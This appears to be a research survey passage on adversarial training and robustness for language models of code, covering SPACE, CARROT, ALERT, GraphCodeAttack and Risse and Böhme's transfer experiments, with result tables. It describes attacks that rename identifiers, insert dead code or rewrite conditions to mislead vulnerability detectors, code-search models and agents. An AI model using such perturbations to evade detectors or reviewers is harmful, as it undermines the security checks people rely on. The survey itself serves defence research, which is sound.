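SPACE's search shifts only the vectors of identifiers (names of variables, functions and classes), and it applies the same shift to every occurrence of an identifier. Altering the vector for a keyword such as `while` might amount to changing what the program does. Shifting the vector for one occurrence of a variable and not another would be like giving the variable two names.

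For each batch, SPACE starts with no shift and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, scaling the shift back after any step that makes it too large. Each step requires running the model forwards and backwards, and the backward run also computes how to change the model's weights. SPACE averages these changes over all the steps and then updates the weights once. The model therefore learns from every point along the search, not only the last, but training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

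Li, Wu and Zhao tested SPACE on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses how data flow between variables. In their robustness test, GraphCodeBERT predicted whether functions were defective. The data come from *Devign*, a 2019 paper on vulnerability detection, although Li, Wu and Zhao call the dataset Defects4J. They attacked the models with the renaming search of Zhang and colleagues and with ALERT, the attack from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* that keeps new names natural. The last column is again accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

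| Training of GraphCodeBERT | Accuracy | Success rate of the renaming search | Success rate of ALERT | Approximate robustness to ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% | 14.8% |
| Data augmentation | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% | 15.3% |
| Random shifts, all tokens | 64.41% | 54.89% | 74.75% | 16.3% |
| Gradient-based shifts, all tokens | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% | 17.1% |
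| Random shifts, identifiers only | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% | 19.8% |
| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% | 22.6% |

The table supports the case for searching. Data augmentation barely changed the success rate of either attack, and gradient-based shifts did better than random ones in both comparisons. But random shifts to identifiers alone did better than gradient-based shifts to all tokens. For ALERT, restricting random shifts to identifiers accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction in the success rate, and the gradient search accounts for the rest. For the renaming search, the gradient search accounts for slightly more than half. Restricting training to realistic changes therefore mattered about as much as searching for the changes that most harm the model.

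Robustness to ALERT rose by 7.8 percentage points, close to the 7.0 that Bielik and Vechev report for their LSTM. The tasks and attacks differ, so the two figures don't show which method is better. The gain is fairly modest as a share of all test samples, though it looks strong when reported as an 11-point fall in the attack success rate. After training with SPACE, ALERT could still break about two in three correct answers.

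The clearer advantage of SPACE is that it raised accuracy, by 2.1 points for GraphCodeBERT and 3.9 points for CodeBERT (from 62.08% to 66.01%). Li, Wu and Zhao argue that work on ordinary language shows the same benefit from perturbing embeddings.

SPACE also helped with code search, which is scored by mean reciprocal rank. Each question scores 1 if the right piece of code comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and the average over all questions is multiplied by 100. SPACE raised CodeBERT's average on unmodified code in six languages from 69.3 to 70.2. Li, Wu and Zhao then altered the test code with the three transformations that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had found most effective. The ordinary model lost 5.5 points, and the model trained with SPACE lost 1.9. This test is easier than the attacks in the table because the alterations were the same for every model, not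 tailored to the weaknesses of the one being tested.

### Does a stronger training attack give a more robust model?

Testing this view directly requires training the same models against weak and strong attacks. *Security of Language Models for Code* summarises such a comparison from *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), which introduced the attack CARROT. CARROT looks for names that mislead the model, as the renaming search of Zhang and colleagues does, but it uses gradients to guide the choice and can also change whole statements. When it changed only tokens, CARROT lowered the performance of the attacked models by 87.2% on average, compared with 75.5% for the renaming search.

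Training with the stronger attack also worked much better. According to the survey, adding CARROT's adversarial examples to the training data at intervals made models 5.3 times as robust on average, while training with the renaming search made them only 1.7 times as robust. The tasks included sorting programs by function, finding duplicate code and predicting defects. These ratios can exaggerate a gain if the starting point is low. A model that goes from 5% to 26.5% robustness is 5.3 times as robust but still fails on most samples. This applies to both methods, though, so the large difference between them is good evidence that the training attack matters. Part of the difference may come from updating the adversarial examples during training, since Zhang and colleagues generated theirs only once.

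EverI, a defence that Gao and colleagues published in 2023, extends the search to every program that repeated changes such as renaming can produce from the original, and trains on the one with the highest loss. The survey reports that EverI resisted discrete attacks better than ordinary adversarial training did. Generating every reachable program is practical only when there are few enough of them, so the method cannot cover an unlimited range of structural changes.

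Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison mentioned earlier in *A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models of source code*. They found that variants that misled the model helped much more than programs that had merely been altered. Besides the way of obtaining training samples, they varied how the loss was computed, what input data the model received and which model they trained. The result is especially relevant here because the study separates the choice of variants from other differences between methods.

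One result is evidence against this view. GraphCodeAttack, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023), inserts dead code that matches patterns associated with particular answers. The training examples came from a version of the attack that needs no feedback from the model. Fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on examples from ALERT and better than fine-tuning on examples from CARROT, both of which use the model's feedback in their search. All three methods brought similar improvements on vulnerability prediction and on finding duplicate code.

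This weakens the claim that training always needs a search that takes a lot of compute. However, the test reused adversarial examples found against the original models instead of searching for new ones against the fine-tuned models. A model can learn to handle old examples without becoming much harder to attack. The training methods' results might have differed more if the test had rerun the attacks on the fine-tuned models, as Zhang and colleagues did.

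Other studies in the survey found substantial gains on further tasks, so the benefit is probably not peculiar to method naming, although each study used its own measure. RoPGen, which defends models that identify a program's author, reduced the success rate of attempts to imitate a particular programmer by 22.8% on average, and of attempts only to avoid recognition by 41.0%. Pour and colleagues retrained models on programs altered by common refactorings, such as renaming a method. Robustness rose by 23.05% on average, while ordinary performance fell by 3.56%. Chen and colleagues used gradients to find the tokens that matter most to a prediction, changed the code there, and trained on the results, which cut attack success rates by 21% on average.

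### Adversarial training of recent code language models

Adversarial training is now a standard recommendation for language models that work with code. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls it the primary defence against malicious requests disguised by rewriting their code. In the survey's version, a program obfuscates harmful code and developers add the results to the training data. Unless the program searches for the obfuscations that mislead the model most, this is closer to data augmentation, and the results of Ramakrishnan and colleagues and of SPACE suggest that it would help less.

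*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) does include an attack on the model. Its system, CodeGPTSensor+, distinguishes code written by a language model from code written by a person, and someone can try to fool it by making small edits to a program. The developers first fine-tune a detector in the usual way. They then attack it using a random 10% of the training programs, combine original and adversarial samples in a 70:30 ratio, and fine-tune the detector again. These limits save computation and protect accuracy on unmodified code. The paper reports that the new detector is more robust and still accurate.

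The defence in *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) has a similar safeguard. The code-search model learns to match each question with its correct code and to reject a manipulated snippet aimed at the same question. One version trains only on these examples, while another also trains on ordinary search data to keep its general ability to find relevant code. As in CodeGPTSensor+, the attack produces the examples before fine-tuning and does not search for new ones as the model changes.

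Models can also be trained for robustness during pre-training, when they first learn from a large body of code. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* describes a method by Jia and colleagues that combines adversarial training with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to versions of the same program and different vectors to different programs. Fine-tuning on a particular task could erase what the model learned, so Jia and colleagues then use a form of adversarial training designed to preserve it. They report gains in both accuracy and robustness on several tasks.

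For models that write code, the computation needed for the search remains an obstacle. *CodeFort* (2024), which tests ways of making such models more robust, left out adversarial training for this reason. It gives the example of an existing attack, CodeAttack, which would have to run the model at least 4,096 times on each training example with an input of 4,096 tokens. That is far too much for a model with billions of parameters.

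That estimate depends on the attack. CodeAttack needs so many runs because it examines the tokens of an input one at a time, whereas a single backward pass gives gradients for all of them. The sketches of Ramakrishnan and colleagues and the vector shifts of SPACE both use these gradients, so they would need only a few runs per example. Developers have access to the model's weights, which they need to compute gradients, so the amount of computation is a weaker objection to these methods than to the search that *CodeFort* considered. It is unclear whether they would work as well on large code-writing models, since SPACE was tested on much smaller models that classify code, search it or answer questions about it.

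## The view that the gains do not carry over to other program changes

Most of these gains appeared in tests that used the same kinds of change as the training. Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme argue that such tests make the models look more robust than they are. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, they trained vulnerability detectors on altered code and found that this helped only against the alteration used in training. Against other alterations, the detectors did no better than before and on average slightly worse.

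If every function in the training data has an irrelevant comment added to it, a detector can learn to ignore comments, but nothing in those data trains it to ignore the order of a function's parameters.

### Training with one transformation and testing with another

Risse and Böhme start with a detector trained on the original code and record its score on the original test set. They then apply one transformation to every function in the test set and measure the score again. Next, they apply the same transformation to every function in the training set, train a new detector, and test it on code altered in the same way. Finally, they test the new detector on code altered by each of the other transformations in turn.

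Let $s(M_a, T_b)$ be the score of a detector trained on code altered by transformation $a$ and tested on code altered by transformation $b$, with 0 standing for no alteration. Every result is a difference from the ordinary score:

$$e(a,b) = s(M_a, T_b) - s(M_0, T_0)$$

The average of $e(0,k)$ over all transformations $k$ measures how much the transformations hurt an ordinary detector. The average of $e(k,k)$ measures how much of the damage remains after training on the same transformation, and the average of $e(k,j)$, with $j \neq k$, measures how much remains after training on a different one. With 11 transformations, this last average covers 110 pairs for each detector and dataset. If a detector had learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general, the averages of $e(k,k)$ and $e(k,j)$ would be close.

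The six detectors are UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, all transformers that read code as tokens. The first five were the best open-source entries on the leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a widely used benchmark. Its vulnerability dataset, Devign, contains 26,400 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. Since 45.6% of them are vulnerable, accuracy is a reasonable metric. The other dataset, VulDeePecker, contains C and C++ code, and its vulnerabilities are mainly buffer and resource-management errors. Only 28.7% of its samples are vulnerable, so Risse and Böhme used the F1 score for the vulnerable class.

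Some transformations are trivial, such as inserting white space or deleting comments. Others reorder the function's parameters, move its code into a separate function, or paste code from the training set into a comment. The eleventh picks one of the other ten at random for each function.

### What the percentages mean

The table shows how many points each detector lost, compared with its ordinary score on unaltered code.

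| Detector | CodeXGLUE, ordinary training | CodeXGLUE, same transformation | CodeXGLUE, different transformation | VulDeePecker, ordinary training | VulDeePecker, same transformation | VulDeePecker, different transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| CoTexT | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
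| CodeBERT | 3.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 8.2 |
| VulBERTa | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| PLBart | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

On CodeXGLUE, UniXcoder gets 693 of 1,000 functions right when they are unaltered and 650 when they are altered, a loss of 43. Training on the matching transformation raises the score on altered functions to 682, which restores 32 of the 43, or 74%. Training on a different transformation lowers it to 643, which increases the loss by 16%, from 43 to 50.

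Risse and Böhme averaged these two percentages across all detectors. Matching training restored 69.0% of the lost score on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Mismatched training made the loss 30.2% larger on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. All four figures are shares of the ordinary detector's loss, which was usually only a few points, so a 77.5% larger loss doesn't mean that the detectors stopped working.

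Averaging percentages in this way gives a lot of weight to detectors that had lost almost nothing. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker grew from 0.6 points to 2.0, an increase of more than 200%. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa had by far the largest losses on that dataset, and mismatched training made those losses slightly smaller. The average loss itself grew by a little over a quarter on CodeXGLUE and about a third on VulDeePecker. The CodeXGLUE increase is 0.7 points, or around 19 of the 2,700 test functions.

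The finding that mismatched training did not help is thus much firmer than the finding that it did harm. The training procedure may account for some of the harm. It replaces the original training functions with altered ones, whereas the augmentation that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used for comparison keeps both. A detector trained only on altered code may become less accurate on all code. Risse and Böhme also compared each retrained detector with its own score on unaltered code. Transformations absent from its training lowered its score about as much as they lowered an ordinary detector's, which suggests that retraining made the detectors slightly less accurate overall but no more sensitive to such transformations.

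### Vulnerable functions and their patches

The transformations test whether a detector ignores changes that don't affect whether a function is vulnerable. Risse and Böhme also tested whether a detector notices when a vulnerability has been fixed. They collected the repaired versions of the vulnerable functions in CodeXGLUE and built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of 26,200 functions, half vulnerable and half patched. A patch may be as small as one added bounds check, so the two versions of a function often look nearly identical.

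A detector that gives the same answer for both versions gets exactly one of them right, so the baseline is 50%. After ordinary training, the six detectors averaged 65.7% on the standard test set but only 43.4% on the pairs. The best of them, VulBERTa, reached 52.7%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have been wrong about both versions in at least 41% of the pairs, meaning that its answer changed with the patch but in the wrong direction.

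If a detector had recognised the flaw itself, removing the flaw would have changed its prediction to "safe". The scores suggest that the detectors relied mostly on features that tend to accompany vulnerable functions in the data, such as a function's purpose or its author's coding style. Such features can produce a decent score on the standard test, where the safe functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones.

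Wrong labels may explain part of the failure. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable. They confirmed a flaw in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. When the original function was never vulnerable, a detector has no difference to find. But such errors would mostly pull the scores towards 50%, and they do not alone explain why four of the six detectors scored well below 50% or within a point of it.

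Training on the pairs raised the average to 59.8%, so the detectors could learn something about what patches change. On the standard test set, however, these detectors averaged 55.9%, almost ten points less than the ones trained on standard data.

Adversarial training does not address this failure, because it teaches a model to keep its answer when a change is harmless and contains no examples in which a small change should reverse the answer. A detector that called every function vulnerable would never change its answer, but it would be useless. Robustness to harmless changes is therefore weak evidence that a detector understands vulnerabilities, unless the detector can also tell a vulnerable function from its patched version.

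### What happens when training covers more transformations

Risse and Böhme used data augmentation rather than adversarial training, and in their main experiment they trained each detector on only one kind of alteration. Both choices make it harder for a model to become robust to other kinds.

Many of Risse and Böhme's alterations barely affected the detectors in the first place. Renaming the function or its parameters changed at most about 1% of predictions. But on the same data, ALERT's search for harmful names turned about three in four of GraphCodeBERT's correct answers wrong. Training on names like those might push a detector to rely on evidence that other changes also affect less, and Risse and Böhme's experiment cannot rule that out.

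In one experiment, they altered each training function with a randomly chosen transformation, excluding the one used in the test. This restored part of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a single different transformation. Their summary that the gains apply only to the transformations used in training is therefore too strong.

They point out that some of their transformations resemble one another, and two of them insert comments. When the test adds a comment and the training data contain other kinds of added comment, the detector has already been trained on similar changes. The partial recovery may therefore come from this similarity rather than from learning to ignore irrelevant code in general. Results for each omitted transformation could help separate the two explanations, since reordering parameters is not closely similar to any other transformation in the set.

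Earlier evidence of transfer has the same weakness. According to Risse and Böhme, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models on names chosen with gradients and tested them on random names, while the ALERT study trained models on its own renamings and tested them on those of Zhang and colleagues. Robustness improved in both cases, but the changes in both training and testing were all renamings. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested sequences of five transformations, but these contained only kinds of change seen in training.

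### Transfer between attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* made a more demanding comparison. It retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on examples from three attacks and tested each retrained model on examples from all three. ALERT and the version of CARROT used there both rename identifiers, so transfer between them is little evidence that the gains carry over to other kinds of change. GraphCodeAttack inserts dead code, which is different enough from renaming to make the comparison useful, although all three attacks keep the edits that most reduce a model's confidence.

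The table shows how many of the adversarial examples each retrained model classified correctly. In authorship attribution, the model must identify which of 66 programmers wrote a Python file.

| Task and model | Examples used in retraining | Correct on ALERT's renamings | Correct on GraphCodeAttack's dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, CodeBERT | ALERT | 88.1% | 57.9% |
| Vulnerability, CodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 73.6% | 60.5% |
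| Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 89.0% | 58.2% |
| Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 78.9% | 60.0% |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | ALERT | 87.4% | 60.7% |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 96.2% | 2.7% |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 91.4% | 41.4% |

In vulnerability detection, models trained on renamings score only two or three points lower against dead code than models trained on dead code itself. This may be because neither kind of training helped much, rather than because the protection carried over. The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time, and even the models trained on dead code reached only about 60% against it.

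In authorship attribution, a random guess is right only about 1.5% of the time, so chance contributes almost nothing to the scores. Training CodeBERT on renamings carried over fairly well to dead code, where it scored 60.7%, compared with 76.6% after training on dead code itself. For GraphCodeBERT, the same training hardly carried over, and the scores were 2.7% and 41.4%. In the other direction, training on dead code gave both models most of the protection against ALERT that they got from training on ALERT's own examples. The test set has only 132 files, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference as large as GraphCodeBERT's is unlikely to be due to chance.

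These results are evidence against the claim that robustness never carries over to another kind of change. However, the test favors the retrained models because it reused old adversarial examples. Even retraining on unaltered code can change a model's answers on such borderline cases, and the comparison includes no model retrained that way.

### Newer detectors still fail on transformed code

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) evaluated 18 models in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*. The largest model whose size is public has 34 billion parameters. They rebuilt the PrimeVul dataset so that, for each type of vulnerability, the test functions came from later commits than the training functions. This makes it harder for a model to score well just by having seen the code before.

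To test robustness, Li and colleagues chose representative models and rewrote the 23,144 test functions in four ways, producing 48,182 variants. The most harmful rewrite negated a condition and swapped its branches. For example, it turns `if (n > max) stop(); else copy(n);` into `if (!(n > max)) copy(n); else stop();`. This lowered performance by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered it by only 1.3%. They suggest that negation does more damage because it moves code around and puts unrelated lines between connected statements.

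UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average across the four rewrites. The researchers attribute this to its pre-training, which taught it to give similar vectors to related versions of the same code. Yet in Risse and Böhme's study, UniXcoder lost more accuracy on CodeXGLUE than any other detector, and inserting a comment hurt it much more than it hurt the others. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a model can be robust to one set of transformations and fragile under another.

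Removing line breaks from the test code also lowered the performance of PDBERT, the best of the small models, by about 6.9%, because its training code had kept them. Replacing every variable name, parameter name and string with a placeholder lowered the models' performance by only 1% on average. This small average reflects two larger effects that partly cancel out, since the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities. *LLMxCPG* (2025) also found a trade-off when it tested its own detector on transformed code from PrimeVul, where precision fell and recall rose.

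Fine-tuning a larger language model does not solve the problem of telling vulnerable functions from patched ones. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B reached an F1 score of 83.7 when the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones. In a test with patched versions, the same model flagged 97.5% of the vulnerable functions but also 94.4% of the patched ones. Its accuracy was 58.1%, close to what it would have scored by calling every function vulnerable.

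Huang and colleagues also applied seven transformations to the test code, including renaming, dead code and extra line breaks, which lowered the models' scores. Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced both problems. After this training, Qwen3-8B flagged 59.7% of patched functions, but it caught only 63.4% of the vulnerable ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where language models rarely judge both versions of a pair correctly and small harmless changes alter their verdicts.

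The newest evidence comes from agents that search whole codebases. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not its patched version. They compared six standard transformations with 21 they derived from real commits, such as moving repeated statements into a shared helper function. They ran every altered program's own tests and confirmed that the original crash still occurred.

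GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code. Its average success rate was 49.7% for the standard transformations and 36.8% for those from real commits. Results varied widely among the standard transformations, with success rates of 66.7% after reformatting, 53.3% after inserting dead code and 23.3% after renaming identifiers. A test that used only reformatting and dead code would have made the agent look quite robust.

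Zhu and colleagues then told the agent which transformation they had used and let it rewrite the altered code before searching it. This recovered 25.9 points on the standard transformations they tested but only 3.5 points on the others. Undoing familiar changes therefore seems not to be enough to handle the changes programmers make in practice, which matters for any defence built from a fixed list of changes. The study is limited as evidence about training because it involved no adversarial training and used only a subset of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve. Finding a crashing input in a codebase is also a much longer task than classifying a single function.

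### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies trains a model adversarially on several kinds of change and then searches for harmful changes of a kind left out of training. Settling the dispute requires that experiment. It should leave out a whole family of changes at a time, such as all renamings or all insertions, because leaving out one type of comment while keeping another would repeat the weakness in Risse and Böhme's mixed-training test.

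For each omitted family, the experiment would compare three models: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training on the remaining families, and one with adversarial training on all of them. A fresh search, restricted to the omitted family, would attack each finished model. If $r$ is the resulting robustness, the share of the gain that carries over is

$$\frac{r_{\text{omitted}} - r_{\text{ordinary}}}{r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

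Suppose robustness to renaming is 40% after ordinary training, 55% after adversarial training that includes renaming, and 43% after adversarial training that leaves it out. Then 3 of the 15 percentage points gained, or 20%, carry over from training on other changes. If this share were near zero for every family of program changes, Risse and Böhme's conclusion would extend to adversarial training. If it were large, their result would reflect a limit of augmentation, or of training on one transformation at a time.

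Adding models trained on the same families without a search would show which of these explanations is right. The training data for every model should also include some unaltered code, and the tests should include patched functions, so that a detector can't appear robust by giving every function the same answer. This would take considerable computation, though using four or five families instead of 11 separate transformations would reduce the number of models to train. Risse and Böhme's experiments took about 60 days on one A100 graphics card, even without a search.

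## How far measurement and search strength explain the disagreement

The largest gain in type inference was 7 points, while the average gain for the method-naming LSTM was 14. But these figures are in different units, and much of the gain in method naming comes from better scores on unmodified code. Judging by the results of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, their gradient-guided search explains much of the remaining gap, but not all.

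### Two studies with different measures

| | Bielik and Vechev | Ramakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer the type at one position | Name a method |
| Training data | 1,000 programs with 139,915 samples | 150,000 methods from each of four datasets |
| Test data | 1,000 programs with 121,153 samples | 20,000 methods from each dataset |
| Training search | 20 random modifications per sample in every epoch | Eight transformations, with tokens chosen by gradient every one or two epochs |
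| Main test attack | 1,300 random modifications per sample | Eight transformations per method, with tokens chosen by gradient |
| Changes allowed | Label-preserving, many at once | Semantics-preserving, one at a time |
| Measure | Share of samples with no wrong answer under any tested change | Average F1 under attack |
| Gain | 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points | 2.8 to 16.0 F1 points |

Two attacks can lower the average F1 equally but leave very different shares of methods with fully correct names. Suppose a model correctly names 100 methods, each with a three-word name. If an attack makes it drop one word from every name, each prediction has an F1 of 80, so the average is 80, but no name is fully correct and the share of methods that survive is 0%. If the attack instead makes every word wrong in 20 names and leaves the other 80 unchanged, the average F1 is again 80, but the share that survives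 is 80%.

An average F1 of 80 could mean that anywhere from 0% to 80% of the names are still predicted exactly, and only the individual predictions can show the actual share. Similarly, a rise of 14 F1 points could mean that the model got one more word right in many names or that it fully recovered a smaller number of names.

The gap looks even wider in relative terms. The LSTM's 14-point gain is a 74% improvement because its F1 under attack started at only about 20. In type inference, the LSTM's 7-point gain is a 16% improvement from a starting robustness of 44.9%.

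### Splitting the gain in F1

A model's F1 under attack can rise because the model names unmodified methods better or because the attack does less damage. If $C$ is the F1 on unmodified code, $A$ the F1 under attack and $L = C - A$ the loss that the attack causes, then

$$\Delta A = \Delta C - \Delta L$$

On py150, one of the two Python datasets, adversarial training raised the LSTM's F1 under attack by 15.1 points, from 22.0 to 37.1. About half of that gain also appeared on unmodified code, where F1 rose by 7.5 points, from 34.3 to 41.8. The other 7.6 points came from greater robustness, as the attack lowered F1 by 4.7 points after adversarial training, compared with 12.3 before.

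The table gives the same split for both models on all four datasets.

| Model | Dataset | Gain under attack | From better F1 on unmodified code | From a smaller loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | java-small | 8.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| LSTM | csn/java | 15.6 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| LSTM | csn/python | 16.0 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| LSTM | py150 | 15.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| code2seq | java-small | 7.0 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
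| code2seq | csn/java | 7.9 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| code2seq | csn/python | 2.8 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| code2seq | py150 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 |

For code2seq on csn/python, the score on unmodified code hardly changed, so the whole 2.8-point gain came from a smaller loss under attack. Across the four datasets, better performance on unmodified code accounted for about 42% of the LSTM's gain but only 17% of code2seq's.

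In type inference, the LSTM's robustness rose by 7.0 points although its accuracy fell by 0.7, so its loss under attack shrank by 7.7 points, almost the same as on py150. The units differ, so the match means little in itself, but it shows how much of the contrast between 15.1 and 7.0 comes from accuracy on unmodified code. The proportional reductions in loss are still far apart, at 62% for the method-naming model and 18% for the type-inference model.

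To protect performance on unmodified code, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.4 and the adversarial loss a weight of 0.6, whereas Bielik and Vechev's objective has no separate term for the original program. This difference may help explain why accuracy fell in one study and not in the other. It doesn't explain why the LSTM improved so much, because data augmentation also included the ordinary loss and raised the average F1 on unmodified code by only 0.4 points. The models may have benefited from seeing more varied programs.

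### Why no search can try everything

An attacker with eight transformations has $8^k$ possible sequences of length $k$. Most of the transformations also require the attacker to choose a name or a string. The models' input vocabulary has 15,000 entries, so there are roughly $15{,}000^3$, or 3.4 trillion, ways to rename the parameters of a three-parameter method.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the sequence with the highest loss is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. They contrast this with images, where finding an adversarial example is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

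The proof starts from one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, which is to decide whether there is a string that several given finite automata all accept. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, changes state as it reads, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

The proof turns this question into an attack on a program that stores each automaton's current state in its own variable. One transformation takes a letter and updates every variable to the state its automaton would enter after reading that letter. Another does nothing, so that a sequence of transformations can also represent a shorter string. The loss is 1 if all the variables hold accepting states and 0 otherwise. The highest possible loss is therefore 1 exactly when there is a string that all the automata accept, so anyone who could always find the sequence with the highest loss could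 answer the original question.

Suppose one automaton accepts strings with an odd number of letters, and another accepts strings whose length is a multiple of three. Their variables count the letters modulo 2 and modulo 3, and both start at 0. After three steps the variables hold 1 and 0, which are both accepting states, so the loss becomes 1.

With $m$ automata of at most $n$ states each, the attack may need up to $n^m$ steps. The theorem thus concerns very long sequences, and it uses an artificial loss function rather than a trained network's. It makes it very unlikely that any fast method is exact in every case, but it has little bearing on the single transformations used in training, where the difficulty comes from the number of possible names.

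### Random and gradient-guided search

Bielik and Vechev considered both kinds of search and used random search. It is fast and simple, and it works for any change that a program can generate, including new parameters and inserted expressions. But it uses no information about which positions matter or which new names would do harm.

The size of the gradient at each position shows how strongly that position affects the loss, so a search can concentrate on the positions that matter most. The search can also use the gradient to choose a replacement, as in the renaming attack of Yefet, Alon and Yahav. However, this only works when one value replaces another. The gradient can't be used to choose a new loop or conditional to insert, because no entry in the vocabulary stands for a whole piece of syntax tree.

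The sketches of Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid part of this limit by fixing the structure in advance and using the gradient to choose what fills a hole. Their dead code always has the form `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }` and goes at the beginning or end of the method. The structural changes in the type-inference study are more varied than a sketch with a single hole can cover, with random expressions up to three levels deep at many places in the file.

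*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Strike, a more recent attack that uses a language model to propose structural changes: inserting dead code, rewriting loops and conditionals, or reordering independent statements. Strike keeps the version that most harms the target model's predictions, then searches for variable names that also harm them. It needs no gradients and isn't tied to fixed templates, but the language model's suggestions limit what it can find.

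Renaming hurts the model much more when a gradient chooses the name. On java-small, giving one parameter a random name lowered the ordinary LSTM's F1 by 0.3 points, while a name chosen by gradient lowered it by 3.0. For a try/catch block, the loss rose from 2.5 points to 9.4. Unrolling a loop leaves no name to choose, so the gradient could not help there.

The effect on training is smaller. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four datasets. "Random tokens" means adversarial training that still picks the most harmful of the eight transformations but fills the hole with random tokens.

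| Model | Training | Unmodified code | Random attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | ordinary | 33.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| LSTM | data augmentation | 33.7 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| LSTM | adversarial, random tokens | 39.1 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| LSTM | adversarial, gradient tokens | 39.1 | 35.2 | 33.5 |
| code2seq | ordinary | 39.4 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| code2seq | data augmentation | 39.6 | 27.7 | 22.1 |
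| code2seq | adversarial, random tokens | 40.0 | 29.6 | 25.2 |
| code2seq | adversarial, gradient tokens | 40.4 | 30.5 | 28.1 |

Training with random tokens alone gave the LSTM about three-quarters of its total gain under the gradient attack and code2seq about half. The random choice of names in the search is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the gains in type inference were small.

The choice of test attack also affects what a study can detect. Under the random attack, the two adversarially trained LSTMs score almost the same, at 34.7 and 35.2. Under the gradient attack, their scores differ by more than three points. A random test can therefore hide both the benefit of a better training search and the weaknesses that remain.

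### Twenty tries in training and 1,300 in testing

Random search can make up for poor guesses with a large number of them. If a share $p$ of all possible modifications fools the model, then $n$ independent tries find at least one of these with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose one modification in 1,000 fools the model on a particular sample. The 20 tries that Bielik and Vechev used in each epoch of training would have a 2.0% chance of finding one, while the 1,300 tries in their test would have a 72.8% chance. The test would usually expose a weakness that any one epoch of training would probably miss.

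Training narrows the gap by drawing new modifications in every epoch. Over the 10 to 20 epochs, each sample gets 200 to 400 tries, which raises the probability of finding a harmful modification at least once to between 18% and 33%. Even at a 2% chance per sample, the 139,915 samples would give the network almost 2,800 harmful examples per epoch, and what it learns from one program may carry over to similar ones.

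This calculation is simplified, since the weights change during training and $p$ differs between samples, but it does show which weaknesses training is likely to catch. Twenty tries have an even chance of finding a weakness that about one modification in 30 triggers, and 1,300 tries have an even chance of finding one that about one in 1,900 triggers. A weakness between these two rates is more likely to turn up in the test than in a given epoch of training.

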